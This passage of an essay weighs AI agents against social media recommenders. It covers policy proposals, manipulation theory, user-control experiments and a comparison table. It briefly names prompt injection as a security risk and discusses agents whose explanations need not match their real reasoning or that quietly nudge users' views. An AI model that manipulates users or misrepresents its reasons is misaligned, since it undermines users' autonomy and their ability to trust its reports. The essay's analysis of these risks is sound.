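Kapoor and colleagues first call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. A small company can build an agent on a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the owner may later change its strategy. Models that anyone can download and run remove that risk. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to use their model licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from them, and they point out that Chinese models must follow the Communist Party's rules. They therefore want democracies to fund public models. They also want affordable computing power, because in 2025 they expected agents to remain too demanding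 for personal devices for some time.

The interoperability and safety standards they demand would require each agent to carry a credential describing its model, tools and permitted actions, and linking it to someone accountable for it. Common protocols would let agents from different companies communicate. Clearinghouses, modelled on payment networks, would check dealings between agents for fraud, collusion and prompt injection.

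The credential seems the most useful part for feeds. A platform could use it to admit a read-only agent and turn away an anonymous one that copies everything. But if platforms controlled who received credentials, they would have a new way to exclude competitors.

Finally, Kapoor and colleagues call for market rules. Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking agents that use the same screens as people, and might require platforms to provide an official interface for authorised agents. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. They also want people to be able to take their data with them when they switch agents.

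These rules would have to cover AI companies as well as the older platforms. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It also finds that some agents are becoming platforms, where people can reach information and other companies' services without leaving the agent. A law that opened up only Facebook and Amazon would leave people dependent on these new intermediaries.

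### Privacy, security, cost and creators' income

People can let an agent read their own messages but can't consent on behalf of their friends. In the 2010s, an app that used Facebook's official interface collected data on tens of millions of people, mostly friends of its users, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Kapoor and colleagues propose agents that run privately, which would not give any company such a collection. Comet, by contrast, sends screenshots to Perplexity. A right of access could be conditional on friends' posts staying on the user's device.

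Platforms can reasonably object to agents that log in, because prompt injection makes them a security risk. The objection is much weaker for agents that use an official read-only interface. If a platform refuses to offer one, its users are left with only riskier ways to run an agent.

The cost of running an agent depends on how much it reads. An agent that checks 1,000 posts a day at 100 tokens each reads 3 million tokens a month, which would cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, or $15 at $5 per million. Choosing posts can be cheap, but searching the web and checking claims would cost more. A company that sells advertising can offer its agent free, and many people will prefer that. Publicly funded computing power would narrow the price gap between free and paid agents, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

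The objection about creators' income is the hardest to answer. When an agent summarises an article, its user doesn't see the advertisements that paid for the reporting. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could pay for single articles, which people rarely do because deciding whether to spend a few cents takes more effort than the article is worth. The agent would read the article first, pay if it was good enough, and otherwise delete it in a way the publisher could verify. This might suit a newspaper, but only if readers were willing to fund the payments.

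Publishers would also need the power to refuse agents. If every website had to admit them, a local newspaper would lose its main bargaining tool. A duty limited to the largest platforms would still let the newspaper block agents or charge them for access. It wouldn't help people who make videos for a share of YouTube's advertising revenue, because YouTube would have to admit agents, which would skip the advertisements. These creators would need a share of what the agents' users pay, and neither the Digital Markets Act nor the proposed Digital Fairness Act provides for one.

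## Whether an agent leaves its user freer than a recommender does

Even if the law let everyone run their own agent, people would not automatically gain control over what they read. That control matters because feeds influence how long people stay online, what they buy, how they spend their evenings and how they vote. The field experiments on feeds mostly measured opinions, which changed only a little. Those results don't settle whether feeds make people less free, because someone can change an opinion freely, or lose an hour a night to videos they never wanted to watch without changing any opinion. Comparing an agent with a recommender requires an account of when influence wrongs a person. Philosophers have proposed several, and these lead to different conclusions about ordinary feeds.

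### Hidden influence, mass influence and risk

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness, such as a fear or a mental shortcut, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because people usually know when someone is reasoning with them or threatening them. On this view, a nutrition label isn't manipulative because it informs people openly. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, although the benefit might justify it.

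The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that manipulation need not be hidden, since people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulation is careless influence, whether hidden or not. The manipulator doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons. Engagement ranking fits this description rather well.

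Stochastic manipulation concerns whole populations. If a feed changed the vote of one person in 500, each voter would run only a small risk, but among 10 million voters 20,000 votes would change, enough to decide a close election. The main wrong in such a case is the power that a few people hold over everyone else. Mere belief in such power also does damage. Lazar and colleagues point out that people who think an algorithm directs their opponents' attention may attribute disagreement to manipulation and trust those opponents less.

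Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, doubts that intention is the right test. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, its employees may each honestly deny having any, and few people would ascribe them to an algorithm. Graff asks instead whether an influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the company could have refrained from it. This treats the wrong as a kind of negligence, like carelessly exposing people to asbestos, which wrongs even those who never fall ill.

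On this account, autonomy has two conditions, both matters of degree. People must be able to act on good reasons, and their decisions must fit their wider commitments and plans. False news threatens the first condition, and a feed that keeps tempting someone away from their plans threatens the second.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Anyone who claims that online manipulation takes away people's autonomy therefore needs evidence. Graff needs to prove only a risk of this, not a loss in each case, but even the risk is partly an empirical matter. The paper's examples are mostly illustrations, and it leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

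### Alice's evening

Graff imagines a woman called Alice who means to spend her evenings learning French. One evening her feed on Sharely, a social network, is full of photos of friends at parties, and she begins to feel dissatisfied with her own life. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

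The accounts give different results for Alice's feed, and small changes to the story can change those results. The second row adds deliberate targeting to the original example.

| What happens | Hidden influence | Stochastic manipulation | Risk to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm learns the pattern and nobody intends it | Not manipulation, for lack of a clear intention | Objectionable if it sways enough users | Wrong, because the company could foresee and avoid the risk |
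| An employee secretly targets users who seem insecure | Manipulation | Objectionable if it sways enough users | Wrong |
| Sharely tells Alice that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings | Probably not manipulation, because the influence is open | Objectionable if it sways enough users | Better, but still a risk if it keeps drawing her away from French |
| A friend who doesn't know how she feels invites her to the concert | Not manipulation | No power over a population | Not wrong, because he couldn't predict the effect |

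One concert does little harm to Alice's autonomy, but the harm is greater if Sharely does this most evenings and she gradually stops thinking of herself as someone who learns languages.

Graff accepts that a social network can't be expected to know each user's commitments, but Alice might have told her agent about the French, and it could then hold the advertisement until the weekend. If the agent showed her the advertisement anyway, its operator would have less excuse than Sharely. Graff makes a similar point about a man who has carefully chosen an environmental charity. An acquaintance who knows this and still plays on his feelings about a famine to redirect the money does something worse than one who doesn't know.

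Much depends on what the software gains from her choice. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model a program that chooses whichever action has the highest expected reward:

expected reward of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × its value to the program)

Sharely earns money if Alice clicks on the advertisement and nothing if she opens a French lesson, so its revenue doesn't depend on whether she follows her own plans. A program cooperates with its user when their rewards match, but gains by steering her to the extent that they differ. This applies to both recommenders and agents, so replacing a recommender with an agent doesn't help Alice unless the rewards change too.

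### The case for agents

Lazar and colleagues argue that language-model agents could avoid several faults of today's recommenders, including surveillance. Since a language model can read a post and ask people what they want, they say, users or regulators could forbid behavioural tracking without making the ranking worse. This seems too optimistic, because participants in Wang and colleagues' study wanted to watch more of an agent's suggestions when it had more records of their behaviour. Still, an agent can use one person's records without pooling them with everyone else's.

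Recommenders' need for data also concentrates power. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its recommendations and attracts more users. Earlier proposals to let outside companies rank a platform's posts largely stalled because the platforms kept the behavioural data to themselves. An agent's quality depends mainly on its language model, which doesn't automatically improve with each new user. In July 2025, Lazar and colleagues thought the most capable models of the day might run on personal devices within two years. So far, though, three companies dominate the market for agents.

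Agents might also weaken lock-in. People stay on a network because their friends are there, and an agent that gathers friends' posts from several networks would make it easier to leave. But this helps only with reading. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, distinguish people's power to pull information into their own attention from their power to push it into other people's. An agent increases its user's power to pull, but if everybody has one, a person with something to say must get it past everyone else's agents.

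Recommenders also rely crudely on behaviour. Lazar and colleagues want feeds to follow considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. They add that people may also care about the health of public debate, which clicks don't express. An agent would strengthen people's agency by letting them explain these preferences and concerns in words, ask why it showed them something, edit what it has recorded about them, or overrule it.

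An earlier essay, *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024), called such agents "attention guardians". It compared recommenders to vampires, because they need a continuing supply of data from living users, and language models to engines that burn fossil fuel, because they run on data collected in the past. A guardian would learn about people by talking with them, and could understand even an indirect remark about why a post was unwelcome. It would help them act on their second-order preferences, meaning what they want to want. It might even be mildly paternalistic, provided it was open about this.

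Such a guardian might notify Alice that it had held back the party photos until she finished her French lesson. The influence is open and supports a commitment she made herself. The delay would be much harder to defend if the guardian's maker had decided that everybody should learn French.

### What an agent may take away

Someone who reads a newspaper, two social networks and a group chat gets four partial selections from different people and companies. A slant in one affects only part of what they read, and the others may expose it. If an agent chooses what to show from all four, its leanings affect everything they read. Switching to another agent may not help much, because the three models that Pagan's team tested all favoured polarising posts. Keeping at least one source outside the agent would be an easy safeguard.

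Lazar has a related worry about "universal intermediaries", his term for agents that stand between people and all their digital technology. They govern their users by making some things easy and others impossible, which gives great power to whoever shapes them. He imagines a billionaire who buys a company that makes AI companions and has them quietly nudge users towards conservative views. He hopes people will be able to run capable agents themselves.

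Following a user's stated wishes can also narrow a feed, as Milli's simulation showed. Lazar and colleagues nevertheless consider fears of a "filter bubble" exaggerated, because most people who could shut themselves off from other views don't, and because users can tell an agent to look for variety. People may also ask for what they would ideally read, which Khambatta's participants enjoyed less.

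Liu and colleagues leave open which of a person's conflicting wishes an agent should serve. Coherence is a reason to favour earlier commitments, but Graff also says that autonomous people revise their commitments as they learn. An agent that held Alice to her commitment to French long after she had lost interest would be serving a wish she no longer had.

Some wishes result from pressure. Philosophers discuss a "deferential wife" who has learned to put her husband's interests first and sincerely wants to. Graff uses the case to argue that agreement among a person's own desires is not enough for autonomy. An agent that carried out her instructions perfectly would leave her no freer. In a milder case, X's algorithm led some people to follow activists, and they might now sincerely ask an agent for more activist content.

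An agent's explanations may not give its real reasons. Lazar and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning does not perfectly reflect the process behind its answer. MySky's panel shows how each part of the ranking affected a post's position, whereas an agent's explanation is itself generated text. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research roadmap, reports that users of agentic recommenders often can't tell how the agent reaches a decision and have little control over the process. It proposes showing intermediate steps and letting users veto a line of reasoning.

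People may also misjudge who made a choice. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that act on their own, found that controls over this autonomy were often neither fully enforced nor visible to users. One participant had scheduled her companion's activity herself but credited the agent with choosing what to do next. Developers' prompts and defaults also shape such choices, and a user who thinks the agent decided on its own has no reason to look for the company's influence.

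An agent also reduces its user's privacy, because it needs intimate information to tell Alice's lasting commitments from her mood this evening. Lazar and colleagues accept that the more accurate these user models become, the more important it is that users control them tightly. Ending mass tracking could therefore reduce the amount of personal data in circulation but leave each person with a single, far more revealing file.

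Finally, delegation may weaken judgement. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that relying on recommenders may change people as moral agents, although such systems could in principle help them manage the volume of information. Noticing what matters is a skill that takes practice, and an AI agent that reads everything first leaves its user less of that practice than a feed does. Research on delegation so far covers periods much too short to test this argument.

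### Experiments on control and delegation

Asking users for approval more often does not necessarily give them more control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people in the United States. Participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

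The researchers varied how independently the agent acted. Some participants had to approve every message, while others could only watch. In the "risk-contingent" version, the agent sent messages by itself but asked first if one seemed to contain something sensitive. They also varied whether the agent could use all of a person's information, only what the person had not marked as private, or none.

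People whose agent asked for approval only at risky moments felt more in control than those who approved everything, by 0.48 points on the survey's scale. They also worried less about privacy (by 0.79 points), trusted the agent more (by 0.49) and were better at spotting leaks of private information, so their feeling of control had some basis. Perhaps people stop reading closely when they must approve every message, but stay attentive when asked only occasionally. Letting the agent act without asking made no significant difference to privacy concerns, trust or willingness to use it, compared with constant approval.

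The agent's access to data mattered more than its independence. Privacy concerns were 2.07 points lower when the agent had no personal information, and 1.39 points lower when it could not see what people had marked as private, than when it could use everything. People were also more willing to use these two restricted agents. However, private information was clearly labelled in this test, and it isn't in real email.

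A feed agent might follow a similar rule, handling routine choices alone but asking before it drops a source or saves a guess about someone's health. However, nobody in this experiment used a feed, and the whole session took about 15 minutes. The user can also see a leak in a chat message, whereas the main fault in a digest may be a missing story.

Who starts the delegation seems to matter as well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used the agent OpenClaw, cites earlier research which found that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they hand over a task themselves, and may resist when the system takes it on. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's move from Pulse, which chose what to research, to tasks that users set. The study also describes "delegation regret", which students felt when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if the result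 was good.

Being able to approve or reject what an agent produces gives users only limited protection. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that being free to use or reject something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over what the AI does. Readers of a digest can skip any story, but they can choose only from those the agent picked.

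Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. According to the research reviewed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), they can make people rely on AI more without making the decisions they make with it more accurate, particularly when the advice is wrong. Designs that make people think before they see or accept advice reduce this overreliance, but people find them less convenient or satisfying. A company that judges its agent by user satisfaction therefore has a reason to leave such designs out.

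An agent can also give people more information to judge with. *SoulSeek* (2026) added social cues, such as author profiles and comments, to a search tool based on a language model. Participants who had these cues rated their sense of direction 1.45 points higher on average than a control group did. They used the cues, for example, to look for agreement within a community or to compare commenters' views. Lazar and colleagues discuss another objection, that agents could turn social media into a ghost town where software reads posts and people no longer see one another's tastes. They consider this a question of design, and *SoulSeek* partly answers the objection.

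None of these studies compared an agent with a recommender over months of ordinary reading. They suggest that a well-designed agent can help people keep control of particular decisions, but they can't show that its users become freer overall.

### The three arrangements compared

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how controls have begun to move from fixed settings to profiles that people can edit in their own words. But an editable profile is worth much less if the company decides what else guides the agent, or if people lose the profile when they leave. A user-side agent has a clear advantage over a platform's recommender on both points, while a platform agent may offer better conversation on much the same terms as the recommender. The last column describes the agent its advocates want, and existing products fall short of it.

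| | Recommender with written controls | Platform agent | User-side agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The platform, which gives the user's requests some weight | The user sets tasks, but the company sets the priorities behind them | The user, although the model's training still affects the result |
| What the user can see | Some inferred topics and sometimes a reason for a post | Saved memories and the agent's explanations, but not all of the company's instructions | The profile, the instructions and a log of actions, but not the model's inner workings |
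| What the user can correct | Topics and requests, often with an uncertain effect | Memories and requests, as far as the company allows | The whole profile, the instructions and the choice of model |
| What the user loses by leaving | Contact with friends and followers | The knowledge the agent has built up, unless the user can export it | Little, if another agent can read the profile |
| How much data it needs | Behavioural records from very large numbers of people | Potentially the user's email, chats and purchases, held by the company | As much about the user as they choose to share, ideally kept on their own device |
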